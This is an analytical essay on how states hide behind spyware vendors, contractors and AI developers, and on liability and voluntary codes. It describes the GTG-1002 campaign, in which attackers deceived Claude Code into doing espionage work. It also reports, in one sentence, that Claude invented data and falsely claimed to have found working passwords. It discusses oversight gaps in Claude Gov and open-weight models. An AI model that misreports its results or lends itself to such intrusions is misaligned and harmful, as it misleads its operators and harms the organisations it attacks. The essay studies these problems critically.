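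Investigators can often identify the spyware used in an attack, but identifying the government behind it takes other evidence. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analysed files leaked from Intellexa, including an internal document from 2020 on how to avoid detection. File names and settings in the document matched samples that the Citizen Lab had found while investigating attacks on people connected with Egypt, which proved that the attackers had used Predator. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) reported that someone had used Predator to hack a prominent journalist, and that Intellexa had not answered a letter about the findings by publication. Amnesty International's *Journalism under attack* (2026) said it could not yet conclusively identify the customer behind the attacks it had investigated.

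Even when the vendor confirms a sale, the buyer can refuse to discuss what it did with the product. At least 63 Catalan politicians, activists and journalists were targets of Pegasus around the time of the 2017 independence referendum. NSO acknowledged selling Pegasus to Spain, but *Cyber Mercenaries* reports that the Spanish authorities neither confirmed whom they had targeted nor cooperated with the European Parliament's inquiry. The inquiry got "minimal or no answers" about how national governments bought and used spyware from the governments themselves, several of which cited national security.

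Vendors usually say that they couldn't answer such questions anyway, because clients choose the targets and keep the data. In 2023 NSO told the EU's data protection supervisor that it "does not operate Pegasus and is not privy to the data collected". This claim reassures clients that their operations are secret and helps the vendor argue that it is not to blame for abuses. But an American court has since held NSO liable for hacking through WhatsApp.

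The leaked files cast doubt on this claim, at least for Intellexa. In a training video from mid-2023, an instructor connects to a client's Predator system using TeamViewer, a commercial remote-control program. When a colleague asks whether it is a test system, the instructor says it is a live "customer environment". Nothing in the video suggests that the client had approved the connection. TeamViewer's control panel lists at least ten apparent customers by code name, and there were probably more, because the list is alphabetical and cut off at the letter F.

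The instructor then spends about half an hour looking through the client's logs. They record an attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, along with the target's internet address and the phone's software versions. Another window shows a login page with a username already filled in. Amnesty International concludes that the page was for the client's Predator dashboard, where operators add targets and read what the spyware has collected.

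The video doesn't show anyone logging in to the dashboard or reading a victim's messages. Vendors also have an ordinary reason to connect to clients' systems, which is to repair faulty software. Amnesty accepts this, and says the video can't show whether Intellexa had such access to all its clients or at all times. Still, the access went well beyond what staff needed to read a few technical logs. The lawyer for Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, replied that his client had not "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else", but didn't say what Dilian's staff could see.

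If Intellexa could see its clients' operations, it chose not to disclose them, but other people could choose to. The leaked recording showed web addresses imitating Kazakh news sites, which helped Amnesty link the client's system to Kazakhstan. A government that wants to keep its spying secret is safer with a vendor that really can't see its operations.

### The campaign Anthropic blamed on China

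Ordinary hosted access to an AI model is much riskier for a state with something to hide, because the developer may publish what it finds in its logs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation, named GTG-1002, that the company had detected that September. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

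Anthropic's announcement said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The longer report published alongside it called the group Chinese and state-sponsored without giving a level of confidence. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". These accusations differ in strength, though the last phrase may only be a loose summary.

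Anthropic's announcement didn't explain how it had identified the attackers. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some of the evidence in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and their targets matched what he thought China's Ministry of State Security would want. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

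The attackers' working hours suggest they had office jobs in China, but not necessarily government jobs. The overlap with earlier state hackers is better evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the details outsiders would need to check it. Investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of computers used in an attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use these indicators to find out whether the same attackers have hit them.

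Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no such indicators. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said the report lacked even an "attribution hint". Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps defenders, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's word. The company may well be right about China, and these critics objected to its secrecy without naming a different culprit.

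Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting secrecy would have built its own system instead of using a closely watched American one, and suggested that the attackers wanted people to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the attackers didn't expect serious consequences if Anthropic caught them. Anthropic closed their accounts but didn't publish their names.

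The Chinese government also lost little by denying involvement. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the next day that he wasn't familiar with the report. He objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. Anthropic had withheld part of its evidence, which made that answer easier to give.

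### What customers tell the model

An AI developer can learn things that a spyware vendor would struggle to learn even with full access to a client's system. An operator can use Pegasus to read a phone without explaining why, but users get better help from a model if they explain what they are doing, so people running secret operations sometimes describe them in detail.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described an influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood that was designed to be untraceable. The user ran about 300 fake social media accounts, copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to create a front group, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the United Arab Emirates. But a file of standing instructions for Claude named senior UAE officials as the recipients of the work, and Anthropic linked the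 campaign to UAE officials with high confidence. It couldn't confirm that anyone had delivered the testimony.

Anthropic also found three Iranian operations whose users hid their locations with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution employed them. A user in a Chinese operation disclosed that they were a state information security officer. Such disclosures make a government's legal separation from its operatives much less useful.

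Other cases in the report show how a state can still act through an intermediary. Anthropic concluded, with low confidence, that a contractor rather than a state agency was using Claude to recruit informants in Syria for Chinese state security. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting calls and messages on all the country's mobile networks. Anthropic also banned an account that it connected to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user was building a system to profile people in Iran and the Gulf, probably for government clients. In such cases the government might never appear in the developer's records, because it would be hiding behind the developer's customer, much as Russia hid behind Wagner.

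Account records can also be misleading. In another case, criminals attacked other organisations for about three weeks using a stolen key, the code that lets a program connect to a customer's AI account. The records would at first have pointed to the key's owner. Anthropic also warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because Claude can give a lone criminal abilities that once required a team. States can use that uncertainty, because an intrusion that would once have looked too skilled for ordinary criminals may no longer look that way.

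No one can judge from Anthropic's reports how often states succeed in hiding. The reports cover only operations that the company catches and chooses to publish, and careful users are harder to catch. Anthropic is an American company that sells to American agencies and bars customers in China, so it has more to lose by exposing a US government operation than a Chinese one. Reports from developers in several countries would be more convincing, although each developer might mostly accuse other countries' governments.

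### What Anthropic can't see in Claude Gov

The US government has much less to fear from Anthropic's records when it uses Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, once Anthropic provides the model to the department or one of its main contractors, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system that assigns them can't block a request.

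Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons are only promises in a contract. The court found that Anthropic can't enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model.

These findings rest on Anthropic's own declarations, and Anthropic had a strong motive to say it had no access, since that was its best defence against the charge that it might sabotage Claude. But the government could examine its own systems and offered no evidence to the contrary, which makes Anthropic's claim much more credible than NSO's assurance about Pegasus. The lack of access helped clear Anthropic of being a likely saboteur, but it also means that Anthropic can say little about what the department does.

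If officials used Claude Gov to search Americans' data on a large scale, Anthropic probably wouldn't know unless somebody told it. Its statement that it had never objected to any particular military operation means less than it seems to, because the company has no regular way of learning what Claude does in those operations.

The developer is kept out for good reason, because no army would let a supplier read its classified questions, and a developer with access to them would be an attractive target for foreign spies. The department couldn't blame Anthropic for how the model was used, as Russia once blamed private citizens, because its own staff and contractors would be giving the instructions. But it could keep that use secret without relying on Anthropic's discretion.

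Outside checks would have to come from people who can access the government's own records, such as inspectors general, congressional committees and judges. They could ask for the risk scores and any prompts the department keeps. Such requests may fail, as the European Parliament's spyware inquiry found when it had to rely on governments that mostly declined to answer. Requiring agencies to keep the logs and show them to an independent inspector with a security clearance would do more than asking Anthropic to promise better monitoring.

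### Models with no seller to ask

A state can also avoid the developer by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. No company sees the prompts, bans the account or writes a report about it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models for this reason. The model's developer can't help investigators much because it doesn't know what people do with their copies.

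The victims still have evidence, because attackers have to reach them through real networks and may leave behind files or reuse a server from an earlier operation. Some of Anthropic's evidence against China was of this kind. But investigators can infer less about an attacker from files and tools that are available to everyone. The GTG-1002 attackers relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing tools instead of custom malware, and anyone can now download software that does much of what their system for directing Claude did.

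Investigators who find Pegasus on a phone can reasonably suspect one of NSO's government clients. If they found that an attacker had used a popular open-weight model, the suspects would still include criminals, activists and dozens of intelligence agencies. A state using such a model therefore doesn't need a discreet seller to hide its involvement.

For now, a state that wants secrecy may have to use a weaker model, since the best hosted models are usually better than the open ones. An agency with a difficult target might prefer Claude and accept the risk of exposure. It will have less reason to take that risk as open models improve, and a state that can train a strong model of its own has even less reason.

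### Blaming the AI's decision

AI agents also give states a form of denial that spyware and military contractors did not. A state could admit to running an AI agent but say that no official chose the harmful act because the agent acted on its own. A state using Pegasus can't say this about the spyware, which doesn't choose whose phone to infect. States have long blamed contractors for exceeding their orders, but a contractor is a person who can be questioned and may contradict the official account. An AI agent can choose among targets and methods, but it can't be put on trial.

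An official who says an AI agent attacked a hospital by mistake might be telling the truth. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that a model's behavior can diverge from the goals of the people who trained it, and that the risk grows when the model acts with little supervision. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes invented data and claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

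GTG-1002 shows how records could disprove this excuse. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to steal. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then decided to approve the attack after reviewing the results for two to ten minutes. If a government had been behind the campaign, it couldn't have claimed that Claude did all this unasked.

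China rejected the accusation in general terms and never claimed that Claude had acted on its own. It is unclear whether any other state has tried to blame an AI system's decision. The excuse has a drawback for secret espionage, because the state must first admit that the agent was its own. It would suit an operation that the state can't disown, such as an airstrike on a target that an AI system had recommended.

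International law gives a state little help in hiding behind an AI developer. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. Software that an agency runs should hardly give the state a better excuse than a disobedient officer would. But Russia's denials about Wagner were useful even though they were neither legally sound nor widely believed. Blaming an AI system might be useful in the same way, especially to foreign governments looking for a reason not to retaliate.

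The excuse becomes harder to disprove as people approve fewer of an AI agent's steps. An agency could give the agent a broad goal, let it pick the targets, and avoid recording what officials knew. The developer might still have the original instructions if the agency used ordinary hosted access, but with a government deployment or open weights, only the state making the excuse would have a full record.

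## When a customer does harm, can the seller be held liable?

A victim who can't get a government to admit what it did can sometimes sue the company that supplied the tools or the staff. Many such suits against spyware vendors and military contractors have failed, often before a court looked closely at the facts. A few have succeeded, at least for a time, and the reasons help predict how similar suits against AI developers would go.

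### How WhatsApp beat NSO

In May 2019 NSO's clients used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones. The digital rights group Access Now says the phones' owners were in 20 countries. WhatsApp and its parent company, Facebook (now Meta), sued NSO in a federal court in California that October. They relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, on a similar California law, and on WhatsApp's terms of service.

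NSO first claimed immunity. It argued that it had acted for foreign governments, which usually can't be sued in American courts, and so should share their protection. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this in 2021 because the relevant statute protects only foreign states and their agencies, and NSO is a private company. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2023. If NSO had won, every vendor that sells only to governments could have made the same claim.

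NSO also argued that it had hacked nobody because its clients operate Pegasus. Judge Phyllis Hamilton addressed this argument in December 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024). NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's app and built a modified copy. Clients used the copy to send messages through WhatsApp's servers to a target's phone. The messages returned details of the phone's operating system and memory that an ordinary user can't get, and these details helped install the spyware.

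Anyone with an account may send messages on WhatsApp, but Judge Phyllis Hamilton held that NSO exceeded that permission by collecting information from targets' phones. NSO was liable even though its clients operated Pegasus, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers people who conspire with a hacker. NSO had redesigned Pegasus after WhatsApp fixed the flaw it exploited, which was enough to prove intent. NSO had also broken WhatsApp's terms of service by reverse-engineering the app.

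Hamilton relied heavily on the fact that NSO's own engineers had built a tool to get through one company's servers and kept rebuilding it, so the ruling doesn't make a vendor liable for everything its customers do.

NSO weakened its own case by withholding evidence. It offered some of the Pegasus source code, but only to Israeli citizens in Israel, which was useless for a trial in California. As a sanction, Hamilton treated it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's Californian servers. Pegasus code had passed through them 43 times that May, and the court's power over NSO depended partly on this link to California.

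People whose phones NSO's clients had attacked did worse in court than WhatsApp. By the time of Hamilton's ruling, judges had dismissed suits by a Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean, by journalists at a Salvadoran newspaper, and by Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The judges found too little connection between these plaintiffs and the places where they sued. WhatsApp didn't have that problem because it is a Californian company. The Salvadoran journalists appealed.

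### From $168 million to $4 million

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. The compensation, about $318 per phone, covered WhatsApp's costs in dealing with the attack, not the harm to the people under surveillance. The jury never heard who those people were, because Judge Hamilton had excluded evidence of their identities and occupations.

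The punitive award was 376 times the compensation, and the US Constitution limits how far a punishment may exceed the harm. Hamilton explained the limits under Ninth Circuit precedent in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). If the compensation is significant, punitive damages may be up to four times that amount when the behaviour was not particularly egregious, and up to nine times when it was worse. The ratio may be higher only if the compensation was insignificant and the behaviour "particularly egregious".

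Hamilton set punitive damages at nine times compensatory damages, or $4,002,471. NSO's intrusions had been repeated, deliberate and covert, and it had worked around WhatsApp's fixes. But she thought there had been too few cases about unlawful surveillance of smartphones to put NSO in the worst category. She added that other courts could go further if society later reaches more of a consensus about such conduct.

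WhatsApp was due about $4.4 million in all after six years in court. The sum is small because punitive damages are a multiple of the plaintiff's own loss. WhatsApp lost only a few engineers' time, and the people who may have suffered most, such as journalists and dissidents, weren't plaintiffs. A hospital that closed for a week after a cyberattack could claim far more, even if the attacker was less sophisticated.

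### A ban that WhatsApp couldn't enforce

The injunction potentially mattered much more than the damages. Hamilton permanently barred NSO from building technology that uses or imitates WhatsApp, from reverse-engineering the app and from opening accounts on it, and ordered NSO to destroy the related code. NSO had said that such a ban could put it out of business. Its head of research had testified "this is our business" when asked whether the company still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security.

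The ban covers WhatsApp but not Meta's other apps, and it exempts NSO's government customers, who weren't parties to the case. NSO asked the court to suspend the ban during an appeal. According to CyberScoop, NSO argued that the ban would also stop the US government from using NSO's products.

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta said it had disrupted NSO-linked attempts to trick users into opening malicious websites, and had caught the company creating test accounts. Its supporting evidence was one declaration by a Meta security investigator. According to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026), the declaration attributed the accounts to NSO without disclosing the markers that connected them.

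On 16 October, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She found that WhatsApp hadn't proved a breach of the injunction by "clear and convincing evidence", but did not find that NSO had obeyed it. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes her as saying that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave. WhatsApp had worried that revealing its methods would help spyware companies avoid detection. Apple dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason.

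Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". She has a point, but a judge can't reasonably punish a company on evidence it has no chance to challenge. Courts sometimes restrict secret evidence to the lawyers and their experts, which would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it.

NSO may yet escape liability altogether. Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) says NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides were still filing briefs in mid-2026.

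### The Greek convictions

Greek prosecutors brought a criminal case over the use of Predator spyware, and on 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three others. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) lists the offences as unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems. Meta describes these as the first criminal convictions of spyware executives anywhere.

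The other defendants were Dilian's business partner Sara Hamou, the former Intellexa shareholder Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, who owned a company that had allegedly bought Predator. The Record cites local reports that the spyware was used against more than 90 people in Greece in 2020 and 2021. All four defendants denied the charges. Maltezou and Souliotis of Reuters report that each was sentenced to 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve at most eight years. They remain free while they appeal. The court also asked prosecutors to look into more serious offences, including espionage.

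Journalists had reported in 2022 that Greek intelligence was behind the surveillance. But the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials in July 2024, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026). The suppliers face prison for spying, but the courts have not established which official, if any, chose the targets. A government might prefer that outcome, since punishing a supplier is much less damaging to it than investigating itself.

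### Two cases against contractors

In September 2007, Blackwater guards working for the US State Department opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 Iraqis. American prosecutors charged individual guards, not the company. A judge threw out the first indictment because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards were obliged to give, but an appeals court revived it. In 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. The guard convicted of murder was later retried and convicted again. In December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four men, so the government that had hired and prosecuted the guards also released them.

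The other case, *Al Shimari v. CACI*, was a civil suit against a company. CACI supplied interrogators to the US Army at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where soldiers tortured detainees in 2003 and 2004. Three Iraqi former detainees sued in 2008. They claimed that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning, not that the interrogators had inflicted the abuse themselves (Fortune, 2024).

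The case survived more than twenty motions to dismiss, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026). The centre, which helped represent the plaintiffs, says no other suit by torture victims of the post-9/11 period has reached trial. The first jury couldn't agree. In November 2024 a second jury awarded each man $14 million, $42 million in all, and in March 2026 an appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one.

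It lasted five more months. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims for violations of international law in American courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cisco v. Doe*, in which members of the Falun Gong religious movement said Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government persecute them. The court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). It held that judges may no longer create new grounds for suing under the 1789 law, and that a separate law on torture doesn't cover people who only aid and abet torture.

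The Supreme Court left open claims that correspond to a few eighteenth-century offences, such as piracy. The Iraqis argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to such an offence because the company had sought profit through cruelty and without a government's authority. The appeals court had previously called CACI a modern-day pirate. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that the appeals court nevertheless reversed the verdict on 28 August because the Supreme Court had in effect overruled the framework on which the verdict rested.

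Batt (2026), in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, says the *Cisco* decision nearly eliminated these routes for holding technology companies accountable. The decision doesn't affect WhatsApp's victory, because Congress itself gave hacking victims the right to sue. A foreign dissident whose government buys American surveillance software has lost much more legal recourse than an American platform has.

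### What a successful plaintiff needs

All these cases involved an identifiable victim. WhatsApp knew which accounts the attackers had targeted, and the men from Abu Ghraib could tell a jury what had happened to them. The defendants had also done something themselves. NSO built the route into the phones, and the jury found that CACI's interrogators had joined a conspiracy. Someone could also keep each case going for years. Meta paid for the WhatsApp case, and the Iraqis' lawyers at Patterson Belknap (2026) worked for free. Public prosecutors brought the Greek and Nisour Square cases, so those didn't need a rich plaintiff.

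Even then, a plaintiff needs a law that applies and evidence it is willing to show. WhatsApp won its case in 2024 but failed to enforce the result two years later because it had no such evidence.

AI developers have faced a large claim that met every condition on the list. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors and their books were easy to identify, Anthropic itself had downloaded the books, and the authors' lawyers could expect a share of a large settlement. A claim over what a customer did with Claude would be much harder.

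### Is a general-purpose model too far from the harm?

Some of the roughly 30 organisations targeted in the espionage campaign that Anthropic blamed on China might want to sue. They can be identified, and Anthropic warned those affected. But a company that discovers a break-in usually can't tell whether the intruder used an AI model or which developer made it. It may find out only if the developer tells it, and a developer has reason to disclose less if it expects to be sued.

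Unlike in WhatsApp's case, the defendant would then have most of the evidence. But an American court can order an American developer to produce its logs, and the developer couldn't plead Israeli export rules as NSO did. If the attacker ran an open-weight model, the developer would have no logs to produce.

It would be hard to hold Anthropic liable under hacking law for attacks carried out with Claude. NSO sold its clients a way into WhatsApp users' phones and wanted them to use it. Anthropic's terms forbid what the attackers did, and the attackers got Claude's help by lying to it. Anthropic never agreed to anything unlawful, so it didn't conspire with them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack just because terrorists had used services open to everyone. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also expressly rules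 out suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

In one respect, though, the developer is closer to the harm than NSO claims to be, because a hosted model runs on the developer's or its cloud partner's computers. Claude did most of the work in the Chinese case, so Anthropic had a chance to notice the harm and stop it. That chance matters in negligence law, but Claude's role doesn't show that Anthropic intended the harm.

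To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and so caused their loss. They don't have to prove that the developer intended harm. One traditional test of reasonable care, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent.

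Suppose better monitoring would cost $2 million a year and would stop an attack that has a one in 50 chance of happening and would do $200 million of damage. The expected loss is $4 million, so forgoing the monitoring looks unreasonable. But if the attacker would have succeeded three times out of four with another model, the monitoring prevents only $1 million of expected loss, and a developer could reasonably leave it out. What other models can do was also at issue in the dispute over export controls on Fable. As freely available models improve, developers will find it easier to argue that they themselves made little difference.

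Causation is a further obstacle, because courts often find that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the victim's harm. That defence is weaker if the company should have guarded against that kind of crime. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for hacking ability and publish the results, so they would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. Many American courts also refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which make up most of the harm from cyberattacks.

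Product liability depends more on whether the product was defective, for instance because a safer design was practical, than on how the company behaved. It suits a model sold to millions of strangers better than hacking law does. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product". The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and AI. It lets judges order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. But only individuals can claim, for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost private data, so the thirty organisations couldn't use it.

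Developers face more risk under hacking law when they sell through vetted access. OpenAI knows that a customer for GPT-5.6-Cyber wants to build exploits, just as NSO knows what its clients want. The customer's promise to hack only where it has permission protects OpenAI only as long as OpenAI has no reason to doubt it. If OpenAI's logs showed the customer breaking into strangers' phones and OpenAI kept serving that customer, its position would be much closer to NSO's.

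### The suits so far

The American suits that test these ideas mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including product liability. She declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

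In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI for negligence and defective design. OpenAI answered that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms. A developer would probably make the same defence in a hacking case, but it is less convincing if the developer knew that users often broke the terms in the same way.

In those two cases the user was the one who died. Two later suits are closer to the question of customers who harm others. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator, sued xAI, alleging that users had used its Grok model to make sexual images of her.

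St. Clair's claim should be easier to connect to the developer than the Adams claim. If her allegations are right, Grok itself made the images, and the images were the harm. In the Adams case, the son's own decision came between the chatbot and the killing. A cyberattack could resemble either case. The harm is closely connected to the model if the model finds and attacks a hospital's server, but much less so if it explains a flaw that somebody exploits a month later.

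All four complaints focus on design choices, such as how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. The company made those choices, even though the user chose the conversation, so focusing on them is a way to meet the requirement that the seller itself did something. None of the complaints involves a government customer or a break-in, so they can't show how a court would treat a developer whose model a state had used for spying.

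### Who would pay for the case?

A company's view of supplier liability seems to depend on whether it is the victim or the supplier. Technology companies led the legal fight against NSO. WhatsApp and Apple both sued, and in 2020 Microsoft, Google and Cisco supported WhatsApp against NSO's immunity claim. Six years later, Cisco won its own case by arguing that a supplier shouldn't be held liable for what China's government did with its products.

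In AI, these companies are mostly on the supplier's side. Meta and Google build their own models, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If hackers used an OpenAI model to attack WhatsApp, Meta would have the money to sue and perhaps a commercial motive to embarrass a rival. But if Meta won a ruling that developers are liable for what hackers do with their models, victims of hackers who used Meta's models could sue Meta. Amazon and Google would have even less reason to sue Anthropic, since winning could hurt their own investment.

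Other plaintiffs might have enough money to sue. A bank or a hospital chain could sue over its own losses, and an insurer that has paid for an attack can often sue in its customer's name to get the money back. Insurers may be the most likely to sue, because they handle many similar claims and most of them don't sell AI models. State attorneys general can also sue, and lawyers may take a class action for a share of the money recovered if enough people have lost enough money.

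These plaintiffs are well placed to recover for ransomware and fraud, but not for surveillance by governments. A dissident whose government used an AI model to sort through her messages has no large financial loss to claim from an insurer. She is in much the same position as the Salvadoran journalists, and there is no company like WhatsApp that was harmed by the same attack and could sue for its own reasons.

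### Design choices made in peacetime

Military uses raise a further difficulty, which Mouratidi examines through the rules on direct participation in hostilities. Civilians are protected from attack in war except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers have long used these rules to determine the status of military contractors' staff.

Mouratidi argues that the engineers who build military AI mostly fall outside these rules. If they design a system in peacetime, there are no hostilities to take part in. Once a war begins, the usual test requires that a person's act cause harm in a single step, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Maintaining a system that an army already has may not be enough. Experts who drafted a leading manual on cyber warfare disagreed about someone who supplies malware knowing that it will be used in attacks but not against whom.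 Mouratidi sees a plausible case for applying the rules only to "forward deployed engineers", who work alongside the military customer.

Yet the earlier decisions may matter most, because whoever selects the training data and designs the interface influences which people a targeting system flags and how confident its recommendations look to an officer. Engineers also have to keep retraining the model after the sale, because its performance declines as a war changes. Mouratidi thinks this makes military AI more like a service than a weapon, and so closer to what a military contractor sells.

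This is a gap in how the law describes AI companies, but it matters less for liability than it first appears. The rules on direct participation determine whom an enemy may attack, not who has to pay or go to prison. A programmer can fall outside them and still be guilty of complicity in a war crime, and the state that used the system remains responsible for it, as Mouratidi acknowledges. Widening the rules would not help victims, since it would mainly make more programmers lawful targets. Their workplaces may already be at risk. Iran has attacked Amazon data centres, apparently because of the company's part in American and Israeli targeting.

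Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, countries that have joined the treaty must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Mouratidi applies this duty to AI systems that recommend targets. Reviewers could examine the developer's design choices, including what data it used, and how often the system misidentifies civilians. But the buyer conducts the review, usually in secret.

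In the United States, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, may also protect a military supplier from claims over a defective design. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. Amodei's emails telling the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare are the kind of warning required. The requirement for precise specifications would be harder to meet, because nobody specifies in detail how a general-purpose model will respond to every situation. A developer might therefore have less protection than a helicopter maker.

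A foreign family that lost relatives in a strike would still struggle to bring the case. *Cisco* has ruled out the kind of claim that the men from Abu Ghraib brought, and the family would need classified records to show that an AI system had recommended the target. Anthropic couldn't supply those records even if a court ordered it to, because it can't see what the military asks Claude Gov.

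## Do voluntary codes and outside audits bind AI developers better?

Victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and few victims of spyware or military contractors have won. Governments have also tried to prevent harm by agreeing on voluntary codes of conduct and asking these companies to follow them. A company can ignore such a code without breaking any law, but some private security companies began following one because their biggest customers wouldn't hire them otherwise.

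### How a voluntary code came to bind security contractors

In September 2008, a year after the Nisour Square shootings, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which covers private military and security companies in war. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the talks, and the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan took part. The document created no new law. Its first part restates states' existing duties and divides them among the state that hires a company, the state where it works and the state where it is based. A state that hires contractors, for example, keeps its own obligations under the laws of war. The second part recommends good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it. More than 50 states now support the document.

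The companies got their own code in 2010, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. Signatories promised to limit their use of force, vet and train their guards, and report abuses. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013, when signing cost little and nobody checked what they did afterwards. That year governments, companies and civil society groups founded an association to certify companies, monitor their work and handle complaints. Joining meant paying fees and accepting outside scrutiny, and only about 135 companies joined at first.

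The security companies that joined had a commercial reason to accept the rules, whether or not they believed in them. The US State Department had said it would require membership from companies bidding to guard its diplomats. The Pentagon wrote a related management standard into its own security contracts, and Switzerland passed a law requiring security companies that work abroad from Swiss territory to adhere to the code.

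It is hard to tell how much abuse this prevented. American forces were leaving Iraq and later Afghanistan in the same years, which meant fewer armed convoys and fewer chances for guards to shoot someone. Certifiers also mostly check whether a company has suitable procedures for hiring, training and reporting, which is easier than checking how a guard behaves at a roadblock.

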